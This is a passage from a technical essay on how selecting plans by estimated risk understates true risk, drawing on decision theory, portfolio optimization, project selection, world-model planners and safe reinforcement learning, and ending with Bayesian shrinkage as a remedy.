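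The two effects can also add up. Suppose ten portfolios have the same exponential distribution of losses, and a planner sets the capital for each from its own record of ten past losses, at a stated failure probability of 1 percent. A portfolio picked at random fails with probability 2.3 percent. If the planner instead picks the portfolio that requires the least capital, it will be the one whose past losses happened to be lowest. It is as risky as the others but holds the least capital, so it fails with probability of about 8.3 percent.

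## What makes the underestimation large or small

Picking the portfolio that required the least capital out of ten equally risky ones raised the probability of failure from 2.3 to 8.3 percent. The rise would have been smaller if the records of past losses had been longer or the portfolios had really differed in risk, and larger if the planner had compared a thousand portfolios.

### Noise compared with real differences

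The underestimation is smaller when the plans really differ, because only a large error can then put a dangerous plan ahead of a safe one. In Smith and Winkler's three-option example, placing the options three standard deviations apart cuts the expected disappointment from 0.85 to 0.07, and the planner picks the best option 98 percent of the time.

The normal model turns this into a formula. As before, s is the standard deviation of the plans' true log-odds and e that of the errors. If the planner picks the lowest estimated risk among n plans, that estimate is too low, in log-odds, by an average of

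k·e² / √(s² + e²),

where k is the expected value of the largest of n standard normal draws, about 2.51 for a hundred plans. Take a hundred plans and e = 0.5. If all the plans have the same true risk, the lowest estimate is too low by 1.25, or a factor of 3.5. If their true log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, it is too low by only 0.30, or a factor of 1.4.

The same ratio determines how quickly more data reduces the underestimation. The squared noise, e², is inversely proportional to the number of observations N. For equal plans, the underestimation is proportional to e, so it falls as 1/√N. For plans that differ by much more than the noise, it is close to k·e²/s, so it falls as 1/N. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive a bias of order 1/N for a broad class of problems in which someone fits a decision to data.

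### The number of candidates

The expected largest of n independent normal errors with standard deviation e is roughly e·√(2 ln n). This approximation is slightly high, giving 3.0e instead of 2.5e for a hundred plans and 5.3e instead of 4.9e for a million. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot planners, uses the same expression as an upper bound, which holds even if the errors are correlated. The expected largest error grows slowly with n, so going from a hundred equal plans to a million has about the same effect as doubling e.

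A risk limit can turn this slow growth into a sudden change, because what matters is whether any error is large enough to carry a plan across the limit. Suppose every plan has a true risk of 3 percent, the limit is 1 percent, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. If no plan passes, the planner does nothing. The true risk is 1.12 above the limit in log-odds, or 2.24 standard deviations, so a single plan passes with a probability of about 1.3 percent. The probability that at least one of n plans passes is

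1 − (1 − 0.0126)ⁿ,

which is 12 percent for ten plans, 72 percent for a hundred and practically 100 percent for a thousand. The longer search does not find more dangerous plans, since all of them carry the same risk. It finds a misjudged one more often, and so the planner acts when it should have done nothing.

In this example, reducing the noise helps far more than shortening the search. With the standard deviation halved to 0.25, the chance that at least one of the hundred plans passes falls from 72 percent to about 0.04 percent.

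If the planner has a fixed budget of simulations, adding candidates also leaves fewer runs for each. *ADDQ* (2025) studies Q-learning, in which a program learns the values of actions from experience. In a simple test problem with k actions, it proves that the overestimation after n episodes is at least of order σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ measures the noise. The factor √(log k) comes from taking the largest error, and √k comes from dividing the episodes among the actions. Under a fixed budget, going from ten equal plans to a hundred therefore makes the expected underestimation about five times as large, compared with 1.6 times if the number of runs per plan stayed the same.

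### Heavy tails

The slow growth depends on errors having light tails, which means that very large errors are extremely rare. The table compares normal errors with power-law errors, both averaging zero. For the power-law errors, the probability of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³.

| Number of equal plans | Expected largest error, normal | Expected largest error, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 standard deviations | 2.9 standard deviations |
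| 10,000 | 3.9 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 62 |

With a hundred plans the two are hard to tell apart, so a small trial might not reveal that a large search is dangerous.

Heavy-tailed errors can also make a stricter limit useless. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider accepting only options whose measured value, the sum of a true value and an independent error, exceeds a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to that of all options as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the true values have no upper bound, the average true value of the accepted options keeps rising.

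Tightening a risk limit can make the plans that pass it more dangerous on average. Suppose that plans have a median risk of 10 percent and that the log-odds of their true risks have a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are exact, except that the world model gives one plan in a thousand an estimated risk near zero, however dangerous it is. With a limit of 1 percent, about one passing plan in nine is misrated in this way. With a limit of 0.1 percent, almost all of them are, because very few plans in this population have a true risk that low.

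*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds the same contrast between error distributions. As someone maximizes a measure, its correlation with the goal fades only slowly if the errors are normal, but can turn negative if they follow a power law. Whether the error depends on the goal also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the two are independent, and gives an example in which large errors go with worse outcomes, and more strongly when the error has a lighter tail.

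Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of reward models used with language models. Starling 7B's scores on 16,000 generated texts looked roughly normal, which suggests but does not prove that its errors are light-tailed. A world model that omits a whole type of accident could easily have heavy-tailed errors.

### Errors that plans share

The errors discussed so far have mostly been independent, but plans can also share an error. If the world model uses a wrong figure for the strength of a material, it will misjudge every design made from that material. An error that is the same for all plans does not change their order, so selection does not add to it. The chosen plan's estimate is then wrong by exactly that amount, however many plans the planner considered.

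The shared error still matters under a limit. If the model makes every plan look a third as risky as it is, a planner with a limit of 1 percent behaves like one with a limit of 3 percent. Comparing more plans doesn't change this bias.

In the example with 3 percent plans, suppose all hundred plans share one error, still with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that at least one passes drops from 72 percent to 1.3 percent, but when one passes, they all do. If half the variance is shared, the chance is about 27 percent. Half is realistic, because when Jia and colleagues compared predicted with actual costs for robot movements, error common to all candidates made up about half of the squared error in one set of tasks and 64 percent in another.

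### Rare harms

Rare harms make estimates noisier because simulations produce few of them. If a plan with true risk p is simulated N times, the standard deviation of its estimated log-odds of harm is roughly 1/√(N·p), where N·p is the expected number of harms. Keeping the standard deviation at 0.5 takes about four expected harms, which means 400 runs for a risk of 1 percent and 400,000 for a risk of one in a hundred thousand. With fewer runs, many plans will show no harm and look equally safe.

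Suppose the limit is 0.1 percent, so a plan passes if it causes at most one harm in 1,000 simulated runs. A plan with a true risk of 0.5 percent, five times the limit, causes five harms on average and passes about 4 percent of the time. If the planner tries a hundred such plans, at least one passes about 98 percent of the time.

Ten times as many runs would solve the problem in this case. If a plan passes with at most ten harms in 10,000 runs, the chance that any of the hundred plans passes is less than one in a billion. But stricter limits require more runs. Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, reviews a method that replaces a limit on probability with a requirement that the plan work in every scenario in a random sample. The number of scenarios needed grows roughly in proportion to one over the permitted risk, and he considers that number prohibitive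 when the permitted risk is about one in a hundred thousand or less. He notes that engineers need limits that strict, but people making financial decisions usually do not.

### Sampling error and structural error

Nemirovski also points out that the method requires samples from the true distribution, which people seldom know. Extra runs remove sampling error, the scatter from simulating a plan a limited number of times, but not structural error, the difference between a plan's risk in the world model and its risk in the real world.

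If the world model leaves out the failure that causes most of the earlier plan's 0.5 percent true risk, the plan's risk inside the model might be only 0.05 percent. The plan would then pass the test of 1,000 runs about 91 percent of the time and the test of 10,000 runs about 99 percent of the time, so running more simulations would make it more likely that the plan is wrongly accepted.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides a trained model's error into the standard three parts. Approximation error comes from what the model cannot represent, estimation error from learning on limited data, and optimization error from training that stops short of the best fit. More real-world data can reduce estimation error if the data are representative. But for a planner that runs simulations inside a finished model, all three errors are structural, because running more simulations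 does not reduce them.

### Why more data may not make violations rarer

Sun found that more data can shrink an overrun without making it less likely, and the same holds for risk limits, even without structural error. Suppose a planner trades safety for reward until a plan's estimated risk is exactly at a limit of 1 percent, and nearby versions of the plan share the same error. If that estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the true risk exceeds the limit half the time. With 10,000 runs, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so the true risk in a typical violation is 1.1 percent. With a million runs, the true risk in a typical violation falls to 1.01 percent, but violations are just as common.

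*Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) makes the corresponding distinction for costs. As the number of observations grows, the probability that the chosen decision costs more than predicted does not vanish, but the probability that it costs more by at least a fixed margin does, exponentially fast under standard conditions. More data can therefore drive the probability of exceeding the limit toward zero for a planner that stays a fixed distance below it, but not for a planner at the limit. How much a violation of 0.01 percentage points matters depends on whether the limit marks a real threshold or is just a round number.

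### What "unbiased" means for a finished model

A planner has only one world model, so it helps little that errors average to zero over all the models that training might have produced. For that one model, the structural error is a fixed function of the plan. It can be unbiased only in the sense that it averages to zero over a given set of plans, and errors that cancel over random plans need not cancel over the high-reward plans that the planner considers.

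The average error, even over exactly the right plans, is a poor guide to the error for the plan a search will find. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves a version of the optimizer's curse that doesn't depend on chance. If m options have equal true values, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

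For a hundred equally risky plans whose errors in log-odds average zero and have a mean squared error of 1, the lowest risk estimate must be too low by at least 0.1. This minimum occurs when ninety-nine estimates are about 0.1 too low and one is almost 10 too high. Reversing every sign leaves the average and the mean square unchanged, but makes one plan look about twenty thousand times safer than it is, and a planner that minimizes estimated risk will choose that plan. Validation that reports only the average error and the mean squared error cannot distinguish these cases.

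If only one plan's harm is underestimated, a planner that tries plans at random may never find that plan, but a stronger search could be drawn toward it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) studies planners that improve a plan step by step by following the slope of the world model's predictions. The intermediate plans lead the model into states it did not encounter in training, where its predictions can be poor, and the planner exploits those poor predictions.

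### Planners that search learned world models

Recent experiments have measured this on programs that plan from images. These programs score a sequence of actions by the distance between the outcome that the world model predicts and a picture of the goal. A common planner, the cross-entropy method, samples a few hundred action sequences, keeps those with the smallest predicted distance, samples new ones near them and repeats. The tasks run in a simulator, so researchers can carry out the chosen actions and measure the actual distance. Selection can exploit errors in the predicted distance in the same way as errors in an estimated probability of harm.

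Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, carried out the planner's current plan after every round of the search instead of only at the end. They ran 148 problems with the world model DINO-WM on Wall, a task in which an agent has to get through a door into another room. The success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. They tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, compared with at most 8 percent in the other six.

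Doubling the rounds on Wall lowered success from 39 to 28 percent, but tripling the candidates in each round gave 45 percent, so the number of plans evaluated does not explain the decline. The narrowing of the search seems to matter more. At round 10, about 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, but at round 20 only 44 percent did. In terms of the formula at the start of this section, the real spread among the remaining candidates had shrunk relative to the noise.

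Tian and colleagues traced the problem on Wall to a structural error. In the training images the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving one, and the model had learned both. The planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. Further training on corrected positions cut the share of solved problems that the final plan lost from 52 to 5 percent and raised success to 82 percent. In a smaller test on 50 problems, success was 42 percent after the same training with the old positions and 84 percent with the corrected ones. The faulty model's error on its validation data had been normal.

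Jia and colleagues compared the standard search with one four times as large. On 112 robot-arm tasks from the Metaworld collection, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 tasks with each of two world models, but it lowered the real cost in only 48 tasks with one model and 53 with the other. The errors also depended on how a plan had been chosen. The DINO-WM model typically overestimated the cost by 0.58 for a known solution that nobody had selected and by 0.14 for the lowest-cost of a hundred recorded human-made or scripted demonstrations, but underestimated it by 0.29 for the lowest-cost plan from the full search.

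Another experiment varied only the accuracy of the model, DINO-WM, on a different task, pushing a T-shaped block into place. The numbers in the model's predictor were stored with fewer and fewer bits. In some of the planner's failures, the model scored a plan from the search at least as highly as a known solution. In the others, the search missed a solution that the model would have scored higher. The first kind made up only 22 percent of failures at full precision, but 80 percent at 6 bits and 100 percent at 3 bits.

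A larger search can help a lot if the model is accurate enough. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) compared a search of 5 rounds of 64 candidates with one of 30 rounds of 300. The larger search raised success with a single plan on the block-pushing task from 12.5 to 67.4 percent. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and found that the planner barely improved, so most of its failures came from too little search.

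Zhang and Li also found a large gain on Wall with DINO-WM, from 16 to 65 percent, where Tian and colleagues had found a decline. Zhang and Li used a different trained version of the model and compared only two search sizes, so they could not have detected a peak between them. Their results still support the claim that the model's ranking becomes less useful late in a search. In a maze task, the top-ranked candidate at the end of the small search succeeded 56 percent of the time, against 34 percent for a random one from the same round. After the large search, the figures were 76 and 77 percent.

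None of these planners had to respect a limit on harm, but robots sometimes use a world model to enforce one, in a safety filter that overrides dangerous actions. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that errors in the world model can carry over into the function the filter uses to judge safety. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, report that such filters can confidently classify risky situations as safe when the situations are unlike the training data.

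## Measured cases in trading, projects and learned cost estimates

A bank caps each trader's value-at-risk, and the trader looks for the most profitable portfolio under the cap. Because the bank estimates value-at-risk from past prices, the cap applies to estimated risk, not true risk.

### Traders under a value-at-risk limit

*Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking* (Ju and Pearson, Journal of Risk, 1998) describes two ways a trader can end up with more risk than a value-at-risk limit is meant to allow.

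In the first case, the trader knows where the estimate is wrong. The bank bases its figure on past data that she can also study, so she may recognise portfolios whose value-at-risk is higher than the bank estimates, and choose one of them. She has a motive to do so if her bonus grows with her profits but cannot fall below zero, because she then gains from taking more risk. In the second case, she does not know where the errors are, but she uses the same estimates to build her portfolio. A portfolio that looks good on those estimates tends to be worse than it looks.

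Ju and Pearson calculated the bias under three assumptions about the trader's motives and behaviour. The estimated value-at-risk was too low on average under all three, and in some circumstances the bias was very large. Because the calculations assume how traders behave, they show what a cap makes possible, not how often real traders exploit it. Nearly twenty years later, Danielsson and Zhou (2017) still concluded in *Why risk is so hard to measure* that a bank can easily understate value-at-risk on purpose without breaking any regulation.

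### Portfolios that lean toward the noise

The second, innocent route is easier to study because anyone can run the same optimization on simulated or historical prices. *Second Order Risk* (Shepard, 2009) begins with a manager who must put all her money into one of two assets with the same expected return. She looks at ten periods of returns and picks the asset that varied less. Both assets actually have a volatility (the standard deviation of their returns) of 10 percent, but over many repetitions her forecast for the one she picks averages 8.7 percent. If returns are normally distributed, a loss she expects to exceed 1 percent of the time is exceeded about 2 percent of the time.

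A passive manager who always holds the first asset makes errors of the same size, but without that bias. In half of the trials the two managers hold the same asset and have seen the same returns, yet Shepard concludes that they should forecast different risks because their strategies differ. This goes too far if the managers know what assets of this kind are usually like. They could then move each raw estimate toward the usual figure, and both would forecast 10 percent in this example. The strategy matters to someone who uses the raw estimate without adjusting it and wants to know how wrong it tends to be.

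With many assets, the bias can be much larger. Suppose a manager estimates the covariances of N assets, which describe how much each one varies and how they move together, from T observations. She then chooses the weights that give the highest expected return per unit of estimated volatility. For normally distributed returns, Shepard shows that

true variance ≈ estimated variance / (1 − N/T)².

Volatility is the square root of variance, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 1/(1 − N/T). With 500 stocks (N) and four years of daily returns, or about 1,000 observations (T), N/T is one half and the true volatility is double the estimate. Each estimated covariance may be fairly accurate on its own, but the optimizer combines thousands of small errors by giving more weight to assets that happened to fluctuate little in the sample and pairing assets that happened to offset each other.

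An earlier study splits this factor into two equal parts. Pafka and Kondor (2002), in *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II*, looked for the portfolio with the lowest risk and compared three volatilities: that of the best portfolio anyone could have chosen with perfect information, the one estimated for the chosen portfolio, and the chosen portfolio's true one. For large N and T,

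estimated volatility = best possible × √(1 − N/T),

true volatility = best possible / √(1 − N/T).

So the portfolio's estimated volatility is lower than that of the best possible portfolio, while its true volatility is higher. Similarly, when a regression fits N coefficients to T data points, its error variance, compared with that of the best possible coefficients, is multiplied by 1 − N/T on the old data and divided by 1 − N/T on new data. In Pafka and Kondor's simulations with 500 assets and 1,500 observations, the estimated volatility was 0.81 times the best possible and the true volatility was 1.22 times. With 750 observations the figures were 0.57 and 1.73, so the true volatility was three times the estimate.

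El Karoui (2010), in *High-Dimensionality Effects in the Markowitz Problem and Other Quadratic Programs*, proved the first half of this for a general class of problems, including portfolio choice, in which someone minimizes a variance subject to linear constraints. With normal data, the calculated minimum is about 1 − N/T times the true minimum. He also found that the underestimation gets worse under certain distributions with heavier tails, and that two sets of returns with identical means and covariances can behave very differently. A correction that depends only on N and T is therefore less reliable than its simplicity suggests. The bootstrap, which estimates errors by resampling the data, doesn't solve the problem, because its standard versions generally give the wrong bias even in large samples.

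### From volatility to the probability of a large loss

If the true volatility is double the estimate, a loss level meant to be exceeded 1 percent of the time lies only 1.16 true standard deviations below the mean instead of 2.33. A normally distributed return falls below that level about 12 percent of the time. The article on Risk.net reported that, without selection, losses exceed a 5 percent level 6 or 7 percent of the time. If the true volatility is double the estimate, they exceed it about 21 percent of the time.

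The same doubling causes a proportionally larger error at stricter risk levels. A loss estimated to have a one-in-a-thousand chance happens about 6 percent of the time, and a loss estimated at one in a million happens nearly 1 percent of the time.

El Karoui also gives a figure for calculating how much further a trader who knows the errors could go. If N assets are independent and equally volatile, some mix of them has an estimated variance of only about (1 − √(N/T))² times the true one. Rescaling extends this to assets with any covariances. A trader who knew the true covariances could find that mix, and its true volatility would be 1/(1 − √(N/T)) times the bank's estimate. The table gives the resulting probabilities for normal returns and a loss level set at 1 percent. Its last three columns correspond to the blind, reward-driven and informed planners described earlier.

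| Assets per observation (N/T) | Portfolio chosen without using the estimates | Portfolio optimized on the estimates | Portfolio chosen by someone who knows the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | about 1% | 4.1% | 12% |
| 0.5 | about 1% | 12% | 25% |

A trader with inside knowledge can do as much damage with four observations per asset as an innocent optimizer does with two.

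### Tests on real share prices

Shepard tested the formula on daily returns of about 1,800 large US stocks over the ten years to April 2009. He drew between 10 and 100 stocks at random, optimized a portfolio of them using between 1.5 and 4 days of data per stock, and compared its later returns with the forecast volatility. The usual forecast was significantly too low for every combination of portfolio size and amount of data. Forecasts for random portfolios of the same stocks had no comparable error, and the corrected forecasts for optimized portfolios were nearly as accurate.

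Large investors usually use factor models rather than estimating every covariance separately. These models explain returns through a smaller number of common influences, such as countries and industries. The number of factors, K, replaces N in the formula. For a typical model with 50 factors and 200 observations, the true volatility is about a third higher than the estimate.

In a second test, Shepard used a global model with 98 factors, estimated from 156 weeks of returns, and built 500 optimized and 500 random portfolios. The optimized portfolios were on average about twice as volatile as forecast, and their forecasts were too low throughout the test period. Forecasts for the random portfolios were too low when volatility was rising, before 2000 and from late 2007, and too high from 2001 to early 2007. Someone who checked the model on random portfolios in 2005 would therefore have found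 that it overstated risk, even though it was understating the risk of the portfolios an optimizer would choose.

Pafka and Kondor also had to deal with changing markets. They took four groups of 100 US stocks from 1991 to 1996, optimized a portfolio from each on 600 days of data and measured its volatility over the next 600 days. Volatility was 1.36 times the estimate, compared with 1.19 times in simulations of the same size. A general rise in volatility doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the ratio was 1.44 when they swapped the two periods. When they put alternate days into each half, so that both halves covered the same years, the ratio was 1.22, close to the simulations. Selection therefore accounts for volatility about a fifth above the estimate, and the rest of the original gap probably came from the way volatility changes over time.

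These are the best measurements of the effect, partly because volatility is unusually easy to measure. Every trading day supplies a new return, and 600 days are enough to determine a portfolio's volatility to within about 3 percent if returns are normal. The same 600 days would contain about six losses at the 1 percent level and probably none at the level of one in ten thousand. Shepard tested only volatility, as did Pafka and Kondor. The probabilities in the table are calculated from a normal distribution, but real returns have heavier tails. A severe harm may not occur even once in the life of a system, so nobody could repeat for it the comparison that showed Shepard's forecasts were too low by half.

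One of the errors Shepard describes would have persisted even with more data. Suppose a risk model measures how cheap a share is by comparing its price with the company's book value, while the manager picks cheap shares by comparing price with earnings. The two measures mostly agree, but the risk model does not capture the common risk in a bet on the difference between them. The optimizer therefore treats that bet as return without common risk and makes it as large as it can. Random errors in how the model describes each stock tend to cancel across a large portfolio, but this structural error points the same way in every stock the optimizer buys. The manager's own measure of value steers the optimizer toward it. Shepard's remedy is to add that measure to the risk model as another factor. A safety team could similarly ask what makes a plan attractive and check whether the world model represents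 the dangers that go with it.

### Projects with a 5 percent chance of disappointing

Kettunen and Salo (2017), in *Estimation of Downside Risks in Project Portfolio Selection*, studied how the optimizer's curse affects statements about risk when an organization chooses among projects. Earlier work had attributed the tendency of such statements to understate risk to optimism and deliberate misrepresentation. Kettunen and Salo assumed that neither was present and that every project's estimate was unbiased.

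In their main example, an organization has forty proposals and can carry out ten. The true values come from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and the errors in the estimates also have a standard deviation of 2. The organization picks the ten projects with the highest estimates, which add up to 125. It then calculates a 5th percentile, the total that it should have only a 5 percent chance of falling below. The usual method takes 125 as the expected total and adds up the variances of the ten errors, which gives a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3:

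125 − 1.645 × 6.3 = 114.6, or about 115.

But the estimates are half noise, since the true values and the errors vary equally. Each project's expected true value is therefore halfway between its estimate and the population mean of 10, and the ten expected values add up to 112.5. The remaining uncertainty is smaller than the usual method assumes. Each true value has a variance of 2, so the total has a standard deviation of √20, or 4.5, and the correct 5th percentile is

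112.5 − 1.645 × 4.5 = 105.1.

The organization's stated floor of 114.6 is higher than the total it should expect, 112.5. The floor lies 0.47 standard deviations above that expected total, so the probability of ending below it is about 68 percent, rather than the 5 percent the organization assumes.

### When the correction goes the other way

The usual method makes two errors in this example, and they partly cancel. It overestimates the expected total by 12.5, but it also overstates the spread, which lowers the 5th percentile by about 3. If selection is mild, the second error can outweigh the first, and the method then overstates the risk. In Kettunen and Salo's simulations, the average correction to the 5th percentile is 0.08 upward when the organization picks two small projects out of three, and 1.12 downward when it picks two out of ten.

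Shared errors have a stronger effect. If one misjudged figure, such as the size of a market, shifts the estimates of four projects by the same amount, the best-looking project is the best one, and its estimated value needs no correction on average. But its 5th percentile needs to go up by 1.81 when the true values are independent. The organization knows what such projects are usually worth, so it can infer something about the common error from an unusually high average across all four estimates. The usual method doesn't use this information.

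The largest upward correction comes from a case in which a company can choose three of twelve proposed drug projects. The projects' true values have a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 65, but the errors in some estimates are far larger, with standard deviations of up to 432. For the three projects with the highest estimates, the 5th percentile is −509 under the usual method and +44 after correction. If the company requires a 5th percentile of at least 50, the only projects it can choose using the raw estimates are three small, well-understood ones with an expected total value of 65. Using the corrected estimates, it can choose projects for depression, HIV/AIDS and high cholesterol, with an expected total of 200.

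Kettunen and Salo present this as a case of excessive caution, and it is one if the pool is the right comparison for this project. But the estimate for the depression project is so noisy that it gets only 8 percent of the weight in the corrected value, and the pool average gets the other 92 percent. The company would be approving the project mainly because other projects have done well. If hard-to-forecast projects are also worse than average, the correction removes caution that the company needed.

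This kind of upward correction is less relevant to a limit on the probability of harm. The usual 5th percentile subtracts too much for uncertainty, which creates an accidental safety margin. A planner that compares a single estimated risk with a limit subtracts nothing for uncertainty, so it has no such margin to remove. Its estimates at the limit are too high only in a safe population.

### Why a tighter limit can widen the gap

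Tightening the risk limit to guard against poor risk estimates can make those estimates less accurate, as Kettunen and Salo proved. They assume that an organization carries out either a fixed number of projects or none, and that all projects have the same distributions of values and errors. Under these assumptions, a tighter limit lowers the true risk but lowers the estimated risk by more.

This happens because every portfolio of that size has the same estimated spread, so a portfolio can meet a stricter limit only by having higher estimates. In the example with ten projects, half of any difference between estimates is noise, so if a tighter limit raises the average estimate of the approved portfolios by 10, their expected true value rises by only 5.

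The result depends on the projects having errors of similar size. In a variant, Kettunen and Salo gave half of the forty projects much larger errors than the others. Tightening the limit then replaced poorly understood projects with well-understood ones, and the gap between estimated and actual risk narrowed. The usual method overstated the risk by 11 for the portfolio with the highest estimated value and by 7 for the one with the lowest estimated risk.

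The normal model of estimated risk behaves like the case with similar projects. In the earlier risky population, where the median risk is 10 percent, tightening the limit from 1 to 0.1 percent lowers the typical estimated risk of plans that pass from 0.56 to 0.07 percent and their typical true risk from 2.4 to 0.87 percent. The plans that pass under the tighter limit are almost three times safer, but their risk is underestimated by a factor of about 13 instead of 4, and the typical plan exceeds the limit by a factor of nearly 9 instead of 2.4.

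All of Kettunen and Salo's figures come from models with known distributions. They point out that an empirical test would need records of what organizations estimated and what they later obtained, and that such records would probably cover only the selected projects. These records would be enough to measure the gap between stated and actual shortfalls, because a 5 percent shortfall is common enough to count, but not for a harm that each plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing.

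### Learned estimates of cost

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trying actions and observing the rewards. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost for undesirable events such as hitting an obstacle, and requires the expected total cost to stay below a limit. The program cannot observe the expected cost of a policy it is still changing, so it trains a second model, the cost critic, to predict that cost.

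Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, showed how this goes wrong in a common type of method. The program maximizes the reward minus a weighted penalty for cost, raising the weight when the predicted cost is above the limit and lowering it when it is below. While the weight is above zero, the policy moves toward actions with low predicted cost, and by the optimizer's curse those predictions are too low on average.

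This error spreads to earlier steps because the critic learns to predict the total cost from each step by adding the immediate cost to its own prediction for the next step. An underestimate at one step therefore lowers the target for the step before. If each update adds an underestimate of 0.01 and the program discounts future costs by 1 percent per step, the total underestimate can grow to about 1 over a long run, a hundred times the original error.

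As with any risk limit, the predicted cost has to be accurate in value, not just rank the options correctly. A small error near the limit can move the penalty in the wrong direction. For example, if the true cost is slightly above the limit but the predicted cost is slightly below it, the program lowers the penalty when it should raise it.

Wu and colleagues checked this with SAC-Lag, a standard method of this type. It is "off-policy", meaning that it learns partly from data collected by earlier versions of its policy. This reduces the number of trials needed, but the critic then has to predict the cost of behaviour that the data may not cover well. At various points in training, the researchers ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average cost with the critic's prediction. In both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy often exceeded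 the limit. When they replaced the prediction with an upper bound computed from several critics, the underestimation disappeared and the policy kept to the limit better. However, the upper bound left fewer policies to choose from, which could reduce reward.

Learning only from fresh data may reduce the bias but does not prevent it, so the reuse of old data, which was natural to blame at the time, is not the only cause. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that use only fresh data. These were CPO, which restricts how far the policy can move in one update, and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty more smoothly. In several environments, both methods' cost estimates were consistently and significantly below averages measured over 1,000 episodes.

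Gao and colleagues regard underestimation as a key cause of the violations that occur when these methods are trained. Their remedy stores unsafe situations in a memory and adds an extra cost to similar ones, which reduced violations without much loss of reward. This is weaker evidence about the cause than it appears, because an extra cost near known dangers would make a policy more cautious even if the critic had been accurate. The same is true of the upper bound that Wu and colleagues used. The direct comparisons of predicted and actual cost show that the bias exists, but not what share of the violations it explains.

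The problem also arises when a program learns only from a fixed set of records. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) notes that underestimated costs can lead to unsafe policies in this setting, and it too uses an upper bound from several critics. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains the critic to predict high costs for actions that are unsafe or absent from the records. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that most methods that reuse old data still have poor safety performance because they underestimate costs.

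Of these cases, safe reinforcement learning looks most like an AI planner's decision problem, but its limits usually apply to average cost. An average cost of 1 per episode may mean a minor collision in every episode or a disaster with a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of a thousand. The average equals the probability of harm only if an episode's cost is 1 when the harm occurs and 0 otherwise. Researchers can train a critic on such a signal, but the signal will almost always be 0 if the harm is rare.

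In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) study limits of this kind, where the probability that the total cost exceeds some level must stay below ε. They show that the usual estimators, which either count violations or average the worst outcomes, become unstable as ε gets small. Their method uses only the mean and standard deviation of the cost, which every episode helps to estimate. By Cantelli's inequality, the limit holds for any distribution of costs if the mean is at least √(1/ε − 1) standard deviations below the level. Theirs was the only method that reliably kept to the limit during training in all three test environments.

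This guarantee requires a wide margin. To keep the probability of exceeding the level to at most 1 percent, the mean has to be about 10 standard deviations below it, compared with 2.3 if costs followed a bell curve. For one in a thousand, the figures are about 32 and 3.1. Tangri and Calliess found that the bell curve underestimated the risk in their experiments, so the smaller margins would not have been safe. The wide margin also offsets some of the optimizer's curse, but the mean and standard deviation are still estimates for a policy that the program selected. If the true standard deviation were double the estimate, as in Shepard's portfolios, a margin meant to limit the probability to 1 percent could allow about 4 percent.

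## Shrinking estimates toward a base rate

A safety margin tightens the limit and leaves the estimates as they are. Smith and Winkler's remedy corrects the estimates instead. The planner begins with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true risks of plans that nobody has examined yet, and a likelihood, which describes how far estimates tend to fall from the truth. Bayes' rule combines these with the actual estimates to give each plan a posterior distribution, which shows how probable each possible true risk now is. The planner replaces each estimated risk with the mean of that distribution and solves

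maximize U(x) over all plans x with E[p(x) | D] ≤ L,

where D is all the data behind the calculation, including the estimates and rewards of every plan.

In the normal model of log-odds, shrinkage moves each estimate toward the average of comparable plans, and moves noisy estimates furthest. The planner has to average the probabilities, not their log-odds, before comparing the result with the limit. For a plan estimated at 1 percent in the earlier risky population, this average is 4.0 percent, whereas averaging the log-odds would give the median, 3.2 percent.

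### Why a longer search does no harm

Suppose the prior and the likelihood are correct, and the planner uses only D to choose a plan, s. Once D is fixed, s is fixed too, so

E[p(s) | D] = posterior mean risk of s.

Averaging both sides over all the data sets that could have arisen gives

average true risk of the chosen plan = average posterior risk of the chosen plan.

If the planner only chooses plans with a posterior risk of at most 1 percent, their true risks will average at most 1 percent, no matter how many plans it compared or how it ranked them. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) makes the same argument for values and adds that choosing the highest posterior mean gives results at least as good, on average, as choosing the highest raw estimate.

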